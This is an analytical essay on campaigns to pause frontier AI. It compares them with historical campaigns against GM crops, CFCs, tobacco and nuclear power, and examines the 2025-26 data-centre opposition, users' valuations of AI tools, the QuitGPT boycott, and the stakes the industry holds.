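OpenAI's pause helps campaigners answer companies that say they cannot stop alone, because the company stopped most work on its best models for several days and kept its customers. But a pause that short is weak evidence that a company could stop for a year, because competitors gain little in a week.

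Over 2026 the campaigns turned increasingly from companies to governments. In February the marchers in London wanted chief executives to back a pause publicly, according to Yeni Şafak, but in November they went to Downing Street. KQED reported that the October walkout was meant to get Congress to act, although Irreplaceable presents "big tech CEOs" as the opponent. On 14 November about 150 people gathered outside OpenAI to call for a US-China treaty banning superintelligence, according to an AFP story carried by the Greek site Zougla. Trump and Xi Jinping were to meet the following week, and Stop the AI Race had announced rallies in about 20 cities.

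This division of labour makes sense because news cameras and employees are at company offices, while only governments can bind every developer. Campaigners could still ask each company for smaller steps that it can take by itself. It could publish in advance what would make it stop training, let an outside body such as METR confirm repairs before any restart, and announce a restart on the day it happens. OpenAI did none of this in October, though it could have done all of it without waiting for a competitor.

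## Campaigns that made governments restrain private industries

Private companies build frontier AI, so pause campaigns may find a better model in earlier campaigns against industries than in the anti-nuclear movement. Four such campaigns won restrictions that the industries at first fought. They opposed genetically modified crops, cigarettes, nuclear power stations, and chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-destroying gases once common in spray cans and refrigerators.

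| | Modified crops, Europe | CFCs | Tobacco, United States | Nuclear power, West Germany |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm shown | None proven | Predicted in 1974; ozone loss reported in 1985 | Lung cancer, from 1950 | Accidents abroad in 1979, 1986 and 2011 |
| Target | Supermarkets and national governments | Spray-can makers, then governments | Congress, courts, city councils | Courts and state governments, then parliament |
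| Demand | Keep them out of shops and fields | End their use in spray cans, then everywhere | Warnings, advertising limits, smoke-free places | No new reactors, then no reactors |
| Industry's resistance | Advertising and lobbying | Disputed the science, then backed a treaty | Denied the harm for decades | Won longer reactor lives, then sued |
| Result | No new approvals, 1998–2004 | US spray-can ban, 1978; Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Broadcast advertising ban, 1971; legal settlement, 1998 | Last reactors closed, 2023 |
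| Time taken | About 3 years from first imports | 4 years to the ban, 13 to the treaty | 21 years to the advertising ban, 48 to the settlement | 48 years from the first big site occupation |

### Modified crops

In 1996 Europe began importing soya that an American company had genetically modified to survive its weedkiller. That March the British government admitted that "mad cow disease" had probably infected people who ate beef. Europeans learned from this that officials could be badly wrong about food, though the disease had nothing to do with genetic modification. Between 1996 and 1999 opposition to genetically modified food rose from 33 to 51 per cent in Britain and from 46 to 65 per cent in France.

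Friends of the Earth and other groups pressed supermarkets to drop genetically modified ingredients. The British chain Iceland dropped them in 1998, and its larger competitors followed within about a year. Activists also tore up experimental plots, which made trials more expensive. The number of field trials in Europe fell from 264 in 1997 to 56 in 2002. No demonstration in those years seems to have drawn tens of thousands of people.

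European law let national governments vote on each new genetically modified crop. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg announced that they would block approvals until the European Union had rules on labelling and tracing genetically modified food. Regulators had approved nothing since October 1998, and the European Commission chose not to force approvals through. This moratorium lasted until May 2004, although no legislature had voted for it.

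Harrison studied the campaign against genetically modified crops in more depth than the other cases and is confident that protest changed the outcome. Opponents more often called the crops wrong than risky, and they blamed particular companies, with slogans such as "Monsatan" for the seed company Monsanto. Farmers, consumer groups and religious organisations joined environmentalists. Harrison concludes that activists can defeat a rich industry without a disaster to point to, which is the most encouraging result here for AI pause campaigns.

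Modified crops were also easy for Europeans to refuse, because they cut farmers' costs a little and gave shoppers almost nothing. Europeans were readier to accept genetic engineering in medicines. But American shoppers benefited just as little from the crops and mostly ate them without complaint, so the lack of benefit made refusal easier but was not enough to cause it. People who use AI every day would have more to lose, although a pause on new models would leave them the current ones.

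The moratorium kept genetically modified crops out of most European fields but did not stop the technology. By 2018 American farmers were growing more than 70 million hectares of them, compared with roughly 0.1 million in the European Union. The moratorium was still a victory for Europeans who did not want to grow or eat the crops. People who fear superintelligence would gain much less from keeping AI out of one continent, because a system built elsewhere could still harm them.

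### Spray cans and refrigerators

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that CFCs would drift into the upper atmosphere and break down the ozone that screens out ultraviolet light. More ultraviolet light would cause more skin cancer. Environmental groups publicised the theory, and many Americans stopped buying spray cans, which accounted for about half the country's use of CFCs. Alternatives such as pumps, roll-ons and other propellants already existed and often cost less. In 1978 the US government banned CFCs in most spray cans.

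Makers of refrigerators, air conditioners and foam had no such ready replacement and kept using CFCs. DuPont, the largest producer, disputed the science and shelved its research into substitutes around 1980. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and the following year DuPont endorsed international limits. Harrison argues that the company expected substitutes to be more profitable once global rules obliged everyone to buy them.

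Twenty-four countries signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987 and promised to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s. Two weeks later, researchers announced results from flights through the ozone hole that firmly linked the hole to chlorine from CFCs. Governments had acted on a strong theory and an alarming measurement before they had proof. In 1990 they agreed to end CFC production. Harrison thinks a Friends of the Earth boycott, which turned the British aerosol industry in favour of regulation, may have helped.

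Substitutes already existed only for spray cans, though people often say they were why the treaty worked. For refrigeration, the prospect of regulation revived the search for substitutes, so campaigners did not have to wait until one was ready, but they did need an industry that expected to make money from selling it. Harrison sees no obvious substitute for frontier models. Specialised systems for tasks such as predicting protein structures are the nearest candidate, but the leading AI companies earn their money from general-purpose models.

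Each country also stood to benefit from cutting CFCs even if others did not. Harrison cites an estimate that the Montreal Protocol's cuts would have brought the United States $3.5 trillion in benefits for $21 billion in costs even if no other country had joined. A government that believed superintelligence would kill its own citizens would have the same reason to act alone, but none behaves as though it believes this.

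### Tobacco

In 1950 British and American researchers published studies linking smoking to lung cancer. The tobacco companies replied in January 1954 with a newspaper advertisement that promised to cooperate with research, and then spent decades casting doubt on the findings. "Doubt is our product," an executive wrote in a 1969 memo. The US Surgeon General accepted the link in 1964. The next year Congress passed a law that required a mild warning on cigarette packets and barred states from requiring a stronger one. Congress later banned cigarette advertising on radio and television from 1971.

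Groups of non-smokers that formed in the early 1970s then changed the argument by complaining about the smoke they had to breathe. Studies from 1981 onwards linked this smoke to lung cancer in people who had never smoked. Even if smokers had chosen their risk, their colleagues had not. The companies spent heavily to defeat two statewide measures in California, in 1978 and 1980, but they could not fight every city council. In 1983 San Francisco's voters narrowly kept a law restricting smoking at work, despite an industry campaign that cost more than $1 million. The companies later lobbied state legislatures to stop cities from passing stricter rules than the state's.

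Lawsuits did the most financial damage to the tobacco companies. In 1998 the companies agreed to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years, after court cases had brought out internal documents showing what they knew about the harms of smoking. Cigarettes are still legal in the United States, but adult smoking there fell from 42 per cent in 1965 to under 12 per cent in 2022.

The harm from tobacco was far better proven than any harm from AI, yet the campaign against it took decades and never ended tobacco sales. AI campaigners may learn more from its methods than from its timetable. Parents who sue over a chatbot's part in their child's death could force a company to release records, as the states' lawyers did in the tobacco cases. Campaigners could also point out that people who lose work to AI, like non-smokers exposed to smoke, bear a risk that someone else chose. Neither method would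 stop a training run within a few years.

### Nuclear power in four countries

In the 1970s, movements against nuclear power grew up in several rich democracies, with similar supporters and complaints. In his 1986 article *Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest*, the political scientist Herbert Kitschelt reasoned that, since the movements were alike, the countries' political systems might explain the differences in tactics and results.

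He compared France, Sweden, the United States and West Germany on how open each political system was to demands from outsiders and how well each state could carry out its policies. Openness depended on the number of parties, the legislature's independence from the government and interest groups' access to officials. A centralised government with influence over industry and little interference from courts could carry out its policies easily.

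| Country | Open to outsiders? | Able to carry out its policy? | Result by the mid-1980s | Since then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Yes | Yes | A promise to close every reactor by 2010 | Dropped the phase-out in 2010, with 2 of 12 reactors closed; 4 more closed by the end of 2020 |
| United States | Yes | No | Delay and stalemate | Few new reactors |
| West Germany | No | No | Delay and stalemate | Closed its last reactors in 2023 |
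| France | No | Yes | Construction continued | Still gets most of its electricity from reactors |

The openness of a country's political system mainly affected opponents' tactics. Swedish and American opponents worked through parties, hearings, lawsuits and referendums. French opponents had few such channels and turned to confrontation, and in 1977 a police grenade killed a demonstrator near the reactor site at Malville. West Germans used both methods, occupying a building site at Wyhl in 1975 and also going to the courts, which could delay construction.

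The state's ability to act had more effect on policy. Sweden could change course because its parties took up the issue and its government could carry out the new policy, though its number of reactors still doubled to 12 after the 1980 referendum. In the United States and West Germany, opponents could not win a decision to stop building reactors, but the authorities could not force construction through either. Kitschelt also found that closed systems led to pressure for wider political change, most clearly in West Germany, where a new Green party formed.

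That party later achieved what the movement could not win directly. According to Harrison, the Greens' coalition with the Social Democrats decided on a slow phase-out, but in 2010 Angela Merkel's government extended the reactors' lives, which was expected to bring energy companies about €73 billion in extra profit. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, Merkel faced mass protests and a threat from the Greens in state elections, and she reversed the decision. One company, Vattenfall, sought €4.7 billion in compensation.

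Kitschelt's comparison of four countries cannot show how much a political system matters, because the countries differed in other ways too. France had little coal or gas to fall back on, and American utilities were cancelling reactors before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, as electricity demand slowed and borrowing costs rose. But the comparison suggests what to expect from American protest against AI, which can use many of the same channels. Opponents of reactors had hundreds of chances to delay a project but no chance to decide whether the country would use nuclear power, and the current fights over data centres look much the same.

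### Data centres, 2025–26

In September 2025 hundreds of people came to a planning meeting in Howell Township, Michigan, to oppose a billion-dollar data centre. More than a hundred spoke, and the meeting ran past 2 a.m., Understanding AI reported. Five months later the city council of New Brunswick, New Jersey, voted unanimously to remove data centres from a redevelopment plan, less than two weeks after residents learned of the proposal, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *AI Data Center Backlash Goes Local* (2026). By the autumn more than 300 cities, towns and counties had imposed bans or moratoria on data centres.

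Estimates of the damage vary with what people count. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) found that local opposition had blocked or delayed at least 75 American data center projects worth about $130 billion in the first quarter. The group counted 45 worth $68 billion in the second quarter, according to Tom's Hardware's *Local opposition blocked 45 data center projects worth $68 billion* (2026). Both totals include projects that may still go ahead.

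Two trackers that count only cancellations give different totals for July to September 2026. McLaren (2026), in *Data center cancellations double*, cites the firm Relae's count of 16 projects worth $64 billion, up from seven projects a year earlier. Heatmap News' *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) puts the same quarter at about $130 billion, and the year to the end of September at $260 billion or more. Heatmap calls its figure a likely undercount because only about 60 per cent of projects disclose their cost. Every tracker nevertheless found far more opposition than in 2025.

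State governments followed the towns. *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge* (Bernard, 2026) found that bills offering or increasing incentives for data centres fell from about 32 per cent of the total in an earlier review to 11 per cent in the 2026 sessions. New York's legislature passed a 12-month freeze on permits in June, according to *New York State Gets One Step Closer to a Data Center Moratorium* (Dalban, 2026). In July, Governor Kathy Hochul instead issued her own one-year pause, the first in any state, for sites that draw 50 megawatts or more. Maine's legislature had also passed a moratorium, but the governor did not sign it, according to *‘I wouldn't call it panic’* (Long and Webb, 2026).

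Associated Press' *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* cites a count by Data Center Watch in which 12 of 34 winning candidates for governor in November supported bans or moratoria on data centres. Data centres were not among most voters' top issues. When New Mexico legislators proposed a moratorium in July, colleagues called it "dead on arrival", but the incoming governor has since promised to order a pause on her first day (KRWG's *New Mexico lawmakers draft data center ground rules for 2027 session* (2026)). The AI pause campaigns have won nothing comparable from any government.

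### Slower AI, or AI somewhere else?

Cleanview's *Data Center Construction Just Slowed for the First Time* (2026) used satellite images to estimate that American developers started building 8.4 gigawatts of data centre capacity between July and September, 28 per cent less than in the previous quarter. That was still 55 per cent more than a year earlier, and October was the second-biggest month on record. Three buildings, for Anthropic, Microsoft, and Oracle and OpenAI, made up more than a third of October's total. If they had started a month sooner, the quarterly fall would have been about 14 per cent.

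Cleanview estimates that the data centres started in 2026 will cost about $1 trillion to build and equip, roughly four times Heatmap's $260 billion figure for cancelled projects. The comparison is imprecise because the figures come from different firms and the cancelled projects were often at an early stage. It also does not account for developers who lost one site and found another.

The new state pauses could matter more, because a developer cannot escape them by moving to the next county. Nine states that together have 41 per cent of planned American capacity have a governor or governor-elect who has imposed or promised a pause. But Thomas (2026), in *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America's Planned Data Centers*, expects pauses in some of the largest markets and new regulation rather than an end to the boom. Most of the pledges concern projects that have not broken ground,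 and 58 gigawatts are already under construction, nearly as much as the 65 gigawatts in operation. Cleanview estimates that data centres opening today were decided on two years ago, so refusals in 2026 would start to limit computing power around 2028. Even then, the companies could protect their training runs by cutting other uses first.

The companies would still face local opposition if they moved abroad. The News International's *Data centre backlash hits $42bn of Europe projects* (2026) reports that Scotland has frozen planning permission for the largest sites, and that South Korean officials announced a rule requiring the consent of most residents within 200 metres.

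Local opposition can therefore raise the price of computing power and delay some of it. Years of delay helped lead American utilities to stop ordering reactors, but utilities could still generate electricity to sell by burning coal. An AI company short of computing power has more reason to keep looking for land. The most likely effect on frontier AI is a modest delay, which would come too late to affect the models that companies are training now.

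### Do the neighbours want a pause?

Most opponents of data centres object to the buildings' effects on the neighbourhood. Almost two-thirds of the speakers in Howell Township raised concerns about water, which are greatly exaggerated according to Understanding AI. In New Hampshire, Governor Kelly Ayotte supports a moratorium because of energy, water and environmental costs (New Hampshire Bulletin's *Lawmakers say push from public, governor behind new batch* (2026)). Junie Joseph, a Colorado legislator who is drafting a moratorium, told reporters, "The concern is not about the technology itself" (KUNC's *Colorado lawmakers will try again to regulate data centers* (2026)).

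Companies can meet these objections and still train just as many models. They can bring their own power supply, pay for grid upgrades and recycle water. Colorado's governor-elect would consider tax incentives for data centres in towns that are losing coal plants. In New Mexico, Micaela Lara Cadena, a sponsor of the original moratorium, fears that politicians who helped bring in a huge campus for Oracle and OpenAI now support a pause to weaken the rules that follow it. Rules on water and electricity could satisfy the neighbours without limiting AI training, just as the test ban ended much of the fallout without removing the weapons.

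Some people want to stop data centres and pause AI. Senator Bernie Sanders defends a moratorium on data centres partly by pointing to existential threats from AI, and the October walkout in Denver called for both a freeze on AI and a halt to data centres. The pause campaigns lack the local campaigns' network of more than 800 groups in nearly every state, with members who have already beaten a large company. A shared enemy may bring some of them to a march about superintelligence, but *Understanding AI* doubts that many will stay involved after they have stopped the data centre near their homes.

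### Which lessons carry over

Local refusal carries over to parts of the AI industry. Tobacco companies defeated statewide measures in California and then lost to city councils. Seed companies won European Union approval for some of their crops and then lost to supermarkets and five national governments. Local refusal works best against things that need a physical site or are sold through shops, so it can reach data centres and products sold to schools and employers. A town council cannot block a model that a company trains in another state and sells online.

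Differing local rules can also lead an industry to ask for one national rule, as OpenAI did in September. In Europe, differing national bans on genetically modified crops led to stricter EU-wide law. In the United States, the 1965 cigarette law set a weak national standard and barred states from exceeding it. AI campaigners who win in the states could face either outcome, but President Trump's order against burdensome state AI laws makes a weak national standard that blocks stricter state laws more likely for now.

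The speed of the spray-can ban does not carry over to an AI pause, because it depended on a cheaper replacement. The scale of the tobacco settlement does not carry over either, because it rested on proven illness in millions of people. Europe's moratorium on genetically modified crops needed no proof of harm, but shoppers could buy the same food without the modified ingredients. Nuclear power lost ground mostly where coal and gas could replace it. Of the four campaigns, only the one against CFCs, whose largest manufacturer had an alternative to sell, ended nearly all production worldwide.

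## Benefits that people would have to give up

Some critics of the nuclear comparison conclude that ordinary voters gave up nothing for arms control but would have to give up something they use and like for an AI pause. Households never used hydrogen bombs, whereas ChatGPT alone had more than 900 million weekly users in early 2026, according to FOX 13 News' *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal*. Social Change Lab, a group that studies protest movements, similarly argues in Waging Nonviolence's *Where is the AI safety movement?* that people are more infatuated with AI than afraid of it, and that the possible gains are alluring.

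The argument depends on four assumptions, all of which need qualifying: that nuclear weapons gave the public nothing it valued, that AI gives people a great deal, that people oppose limits on products they value, and that a pause would take AI products away.

### What the bomb offered

Nuclear weapons made Western voters feel protected against a larger Soviet army, and let their governments employ fewer soldiers. After Eisenhower's administration chose in 1953 to rely more on the bomb, it cut the US Army from about 1.5 million soldiers to under 900,000 by 1960. In Britain, a 1957 defence white paper used nuclear weapons to justify ending conscription, and call-ups stopped in 1960. This spared young men two years of military service at a time when the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament was filling Trafalgar Square with people who wanted to ban the bomb. The weapons also created jobs. At the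 peak of construction in 1952, about 38,000 people were building the Savannah River plant in South Carolina, which made plutonium and tritium for bombs.

Many voters wanted to keep these benefits and still limit new weapons. In Britain in the early 1980s, polls usually found that most people opposed the new American missiles but wanted the country to keep its own bomb. The Freeze suited people with similar views because both superpowers would have kept the weapons they had. An AI pause would likewise stop new models and leave existing ones running.

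The US government also promised household benefits from nuclear technology. On 8 December 1953 Eisenhower proposed to the United Nations that the nuclear powers give some of their uranium and plutonium to an international agency, which would use it for medicine, farming and electricity. The programme that followed, Atoms for Peace, helped more than 20 countries get research reactors. In 1954 Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, predicted that Americans' children would have electricity "too cheap to meter".

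Campaigners against nuclear tests did not have to ask anyone to give up that promise, because power stations did not need bomb tests. The test ban interfered with one civilian scheme, the commission's Project Plowshare, which aimed to dig harbours and canals with nuclear explosions. The treaty forbade any explosion that spread radioactive debris across a border, which ruled out most large excavations, but few voters expected to benefit from them. AI's benefits are harder to separate from its dangers. The chatbot that helps with homework and the system that researchers fear come from the same line of models, and companies use income from the first to pay for the second.

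### What users would want to be paid

The share of American adults using generative AI rose from 45 per cent in August 2024 to 56 per cent in November 2025, according to surveys cited in *What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026). To estimate what these tools are worth to users, the economists surveyed about 1,900 of them in March 2026. They asked each person whether they would give up all AI tools for a month, starting the next morning, in exchange for a sum chosen at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500.

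The economists then fitted a curve showing the share of users who would refuse each amount. The median was about $11.40 a month, meaning half would accept that much. The mean, which is the area under the curve up to $500, was $124.50 a month. Multiplying the mean by 115 million users and 12 months gives $172 billion a year in benefits beyond what users pay. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* put the total at $183 billion by July. The value per user had fallen slightly since March, so the growth came from new users.

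The gap between the mean and median value that users place on AI matters more for politics than the total value does. Half of users would go without AI for a month for little more than the price of a cinema ticket, but 12 per cent refused even $500. Frequent users valued the tools much more highly than occasional users did. Restricting existing chatbots would therefore anger a minority who rely on them, while the typical user would lose little.

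These figures come from online survey volunteers answering a hypothetical question. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also point out that the loss from giving up AI for a year could be more than 12 times the loss from giving it up for a month. The loss may be larger at work. In a November 2025 survey reported by Liberty Street Economics, the New York Federal Reserve's blog, workers whose employers provided AI training said they would want 24.2 per cent more pay, on average, to take an identical job without the training. Workers without such training would give up 11.4 per cent of their salary to get it. The survey measured the value of training, which workers may want because they expect employers to demand AI skills, whether or not they like the tools.

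Americans are evenly split on whether AI is good for them personally. In the October poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, 50 per cent said it was good for them and 49 per cent said it was bad, The Pulse of NH reported. Only 3 per cent called it extremely good, while 15 per cent called it extremely bad. About a third saw a big chance that AI would make everyday tasks easier, and a fifth saw a big chance that it would make people more productive.

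### Using a product and wanting it limited

More Americans use AI than view it favourably. In an NBC News (2026) survey of 1,000 registered voters, conducted between 27 February and 3 March, 26 per cent had a positive view of AI and 46 per cent a negative one, a worse balance than for anything else in the survey except the Democratic Party and Iran (Fortune, 2026). In an April Fox News poll, 54 per cent of voters viewed AI unfavourably, although 54 per cent of those in households earning $100,000 or more viewed it favourably (Fox News, *Meta's $600B AI investment could reshape jobs and America's workforce*, 2026).

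*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five 2026 surveys that recruited people at random, leaving out polls that anyone could join. All five found more negative views of AI than positive ones, despite different wording. In the Pew Research Center's survey, only 9 per cent were more excited than concerned. The ratio of concerned to excited people grew from about two to one in 2021 to more than five to one.

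People can use social media every day and still want less of it. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), the economist Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues asked American college students how much they would need to be paid to deactivate TikTok for four weeks while other students kept using it. The average was $59. But the students would have paid an average of $28 for everyone at their university, including themselves, to deactivate it. Many used TikTok because they did not want to be the only ones missing out.

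AI probably has some of the same effect. A student who writes essays unaided competes with others who use a chatbot, and an employee who refuses AI may look slow. Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked people to imagine giving up AI on their own, so their figures may overstate what people would lose if everyone faced the same limit. But a chatbot also helps people who aren't competing with anyone, such as someone trying to understand a medical letter, so the overstatement is probably smaller than for TikTok.

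People also readily support limits on other people. Australia banned social media accounts for under-16s from December 2025, and polls found that about three-quarters of Australians supported the ban, most of them adults who could keep their own accounts. A pause on new models would have a similar appeal, because its immediate costs would fall on AI companies and their investors.

The fact that critics of AI use it themselves therefore proves little. Tom's Guide's *Would you give up ChatGPT to stop AI data centers?* reports that an AI company's chief executive questioned whether people could live without their favourite chatbot. Regular users on Reddit replied that they would give it up, but they could say so without actually doing it.

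### QuitGPT

The consumer boycott QuitGPT is a better test because some of its supporters did cancel. According to The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* (2026), it began in January 2026 and took off at the end of February. The Pentagon had just dropped Anthropic for refusing to loosen its safeguards on military use (Axios, *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga*, 2026), and OpenAI had agreed to deploy its models on classified military networks.

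In an interview in *Raving Against the Machine*, QuitGPT's organisers demanded that OpenAI's executives stop donating to Trump and to the technology industry's political funds, and that the company refuse to let its AI be used for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous weapons. They did not list a pause among their demands, although Dada reported that members of the group joined the San Francisco march for one in March.

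Caswell (2026) reports in *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT* that the campaigners claimed more than 1.5 million supporters by 2 March, 2.5 million within days, and four million by June. But Farrant (2026) notes that the March count included people who had only shared a message on social media or signed up on the website. Even if all 2.5 million had stopped using ChatGPT, the service would have lost less than 0.3 per cent of its weekly users.

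App data show a sharp reaction that soon faded. Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, reports that American uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose 295 per cent on Saturday 28 February from the day before. The number of Americans using the app fell 13 per cent that day, but by the time Lee wrote, it was only 2 per cent lower than a week earlier. Worldwide, daily users rose 3 per cent on the Monday.

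ChatGPT's share of the American market did fall, but it had been falling for months. Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026) put its share of daily users among the top seven chatbot apps at 57 per cent in August 2025 and 42 per cent in February 2026, with Google's Gemini gaining most. Apptopia reported that in March ChatGPT's share fell to 38.7 per cent, Anthropic's Claude rose from about 4 to 10 per cent, and the whole market grew 5 per cent. It also reported that total use fell 1.5 per cent in April but was still 3.8 per cent above February's level. By then Claude's gains had started to shrink, according to Statcounter's data on website visits from each chatbot, reported in TechRadar's *New figures claim ChatGPT usage at 'all-time low'* (2026).

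Many people evidently switched chatbots, and few gave them up. The boycott showed that consumers can punish an AI company when they can easily download a free substitute, but it mainly benefited another company building frontier models. A boycott meant to slow AI would have to cover all such companies. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called for one on 9 September, the day after Coxon's resignation post. In *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI*, Marcus (2026) argued that the leading laboratories were knowingly doing something irreversible and dangerous without the public's consent. Unlike QuitGPT, his boycott would ask people to go without generative AI altogether.

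### What a pause would leave and what it would cost

Most pause campaigns do not ask people to go without AI. Understanding AI reports that during his 2025 hunger strike at Google DeepMind, Trazzi demanded that the company stop releasing new models if its competitors agreed to stop too. People could have kept using existing models. A ban on new data centres could affect users more, because companies might raise prices or ration access if demand kept growing.

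People usually want more money to give up something they own than they would pay to get it, so voters are likely to mind going without next year's model less than losing this year's. But the loss would grow with the length of the pause. In a smaller survey that Brynjolfsson and colleagues ran in December 2024, the median user wanted only 52 cents to go without AI for a month. Fifteen months later, the median was about twenty times as much. A pause starting in December 2024 would have prevented some of that increase, but not all of it, because part of it came from people finding more uses for the tools, which they would probably have gone on doing during a pause.

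In *The Coming AI Backlash*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire estimates that if AI capabilities keep doubling every four months, the best models at the 2028 election will be 250 times more capable than those of mid-2026. He sees enormous potential for science and education but also expects serious job losses, and he calls both today's near-absence of federal regulation and a "draconian pause" politically unsustainable. A pause until the 2028 election would forgo whatever benefits those eight doublings would bring.

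Supporters of continued development make their strongest case about medicine. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei predicted that powerful AI could achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in 5 to 10 years, and defeat most infectious diseases and cancers. If he is right, a pause will lead to deaths that faster development would have prevented. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), called such deaths "a form of murder".

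The philosopher Nick Bostrom puts the argument in mathematical form in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence cured ageing, so that everyone had the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect to live about 1,400 more years. If the chance that it kills everyone instead is *p*, building it raises life expectancy when (1 − *p*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any *p* below about 97 per cent.

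That calculation compares building superintelligence now with never building it, but a pause only delays it. About 60 million people die each year, roughly 0.7 per cent of everyone alive. Even if superintelligence would have saved all of them, and counting only people alive today, a one-year delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk of extinction by more than about 0.7 percentage points. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic puts that risk above 10 per cent, so a year of safety research that removed a tenth of it would be enough to justify the delay. Bostrom thinks a short pause just before full deployment would often be worthwhile. Amodei also wants to slow frontier AI development, despite his hopes for medicine. Someone who thinks the risk is negligible, or that a delay would not reduce it, has no reason to accept even a short delay.

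A pause on frontier models would not stop all medical AI. Proposals such as Scher and colleagues' treaty would allow specialised models such as AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, which won its developers a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Supporters of continued development can answer that specialised models cannot replace a system that can plan and run whole research programmes. Nobody has yet shown that such a system would speed up medicine as much as Amodei expects, partly because clinical trials take years regardless of who designs the drug.

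Medicine is also where the public is least hostile to AI. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a March poll in which Americans were divided about AI's effect on health care but expected it to do more harm than good in education and daily life. In the AP-NORC poll, however, about 8 in 10 Americans said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while about half said the same of promoting technological innovation, the Los Angeles Times reported. A campaign that explicitly exempted medical research would have an easier time with people waiting for a treatment, but it would have to explain which models the exemption covered.

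## Industries with money at stake

A pause on new models would cost most voters little at first but would cost the companies that build the models a great deal. Those companies are a concentrated interest, a small group that organises more easily than the wider public because each member has much more at stake. The laboratories, contractors and armed services behind nuclear weapons were also a concentrated interest, but they still had to accept several limits.

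### Why small groups usually win

The economist Mancur Olson explained the advantage such industries have in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Suppose a rule would save 100 million people $10 each and cost five companies $200 million each. Both sides have a billion dollars at stake, but each company would spend millions to stop the rule, while few people would give up an afternoon for $10. Larger individual stakes don't solve this problem, because one more person hardly changes a large campaign's chances, and everyone gets the benefit whether they joined or not. Even someone who expects AI to kill them therefore has little selfish reason to join a march.

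Olson thought large groups could overcome this by offering members something outsiders cannot get. AARP, the American organisation for older people, attracts members with discounts and insurance. It spent $3.9 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2023, partly about age discrimination by AI hiring tools, according to Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023). That is more than Nvidia spent in its record quarter three years later.

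The political scientist James Q. Wilson described another exception in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980). When a reform would impose costs on a few and benefit many, as an AI pause would, he expected it to need an entrepreneur, someone who speaks for the unorganised public and often makes use of a scandal. His example was Ralph Nader, who campaigned for safer cars. In March 1966 the president of General Motors apologised to a Senate subcommittee because the company had hired detectives to investigate Nader, and Congress passed a car safety law within six months. Wilson also stressed that some people join a campaign because they believe in its cause, which Olson's theory explains poorly. Most Freeze marchers, for example, could have stayed at home and benefited just as much.

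### What the military got for the test ban

The weapons laboratories needed tests to prove their designs. In June 1957 Edward Teller and Ernest Lawrence, the founder of the Livermore laboratory, told Eisenhower that a few more years of testing would let them build bombs almost free of fallout, which weakened his interest in stopping the tests. In 1963 Livermore's director, John Foster, testified against the test ban treaty, while the director of Los Alamos, Norris Bradbury, testified for it.

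The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the armed services, had long opposed a test ban. In August 1963 they told the Senate that they would accept the treaty if the government provided four safeguards:

- a continuing programme of underground tests;
- modern weapons laboratories that could keep their scientists;
- readiness to resume tests in the atmosphere quickly;
- better means of detecting Soviet and Chinese tests.

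General Curtis LeMay of the Air Force said he would probably have opposed the treaty if the government had not already signed it. Kennedy promised the safeguards in a letter to Senate leaders two weeks before the vote. The laboratories kept their budgets and most of their work, which helps explain why the treaty passed easily but did little to restrain the arms race.

Such bargains can fail. President Clinton promised the laboratories billions of dollars a year to maintain warheads without explosions if the United States accepted a ban on all tests, but the Senate rejected the test ban treaty in 1999 by 51 votes to 48.

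### Contracts and the Freeze

The Freeze threatened the industry more directly, because it would have stopped production. Contractors had spread their work widely enough to make a halt painful for Congress. Rockwell, which built the B-1 bomber, had suppliers in 48 states. In 1983, House members who voted for both the freeze resolution and the MX missile could please the peace movement without taking work from their districts.

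Not all workers in the industry opposed the Freeze. The Nation lists labour unions in the Freeze coalition, alongside retired admirals and people who wanted a balanced budget. William Winpisinger led the Machinists' union, whose members built aircraft and missiles, and argued that civilian spending would create more jobs.

The contractors also had only one customer for nuclear weapons, the US government, which could cancel one weapon and order another. Carter cancelled the B-1 in 1977 and chose to put cruise missiles, built by Boeing, on older bombers. The INF Treaty scrapped Martin Marietta's Pershing II missile and General Dynamics' ground-launched cruise missile, but both companies kept a lot of other Pentagon work. Contractors needed high military spending more than any particular warhead, so arms control did not have to ruin them. The senators who fought the INF Treaty hardest, led by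 Jesse Helms, objected mainly that the Soviet Union might cheat and that the treaty would weaken NATO.

### What the AI industry has invested

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta invested $496.7 billion in data centres and other fixed assets in the first nine months of 2026, up from $257.4 billion a year earlier, according to *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar!* (2026) ("They spent a fortune on AI!"). *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ* ("Tech giants lost $900 billion in market value because of AI"), a Finance.ua article citing the Financial Times, reports that the four planned to invest another $232 billion by the end of the year, which could bring the total to $740 billion. These figures include spending unrelated to AI, such as on Amazon's warehouses.

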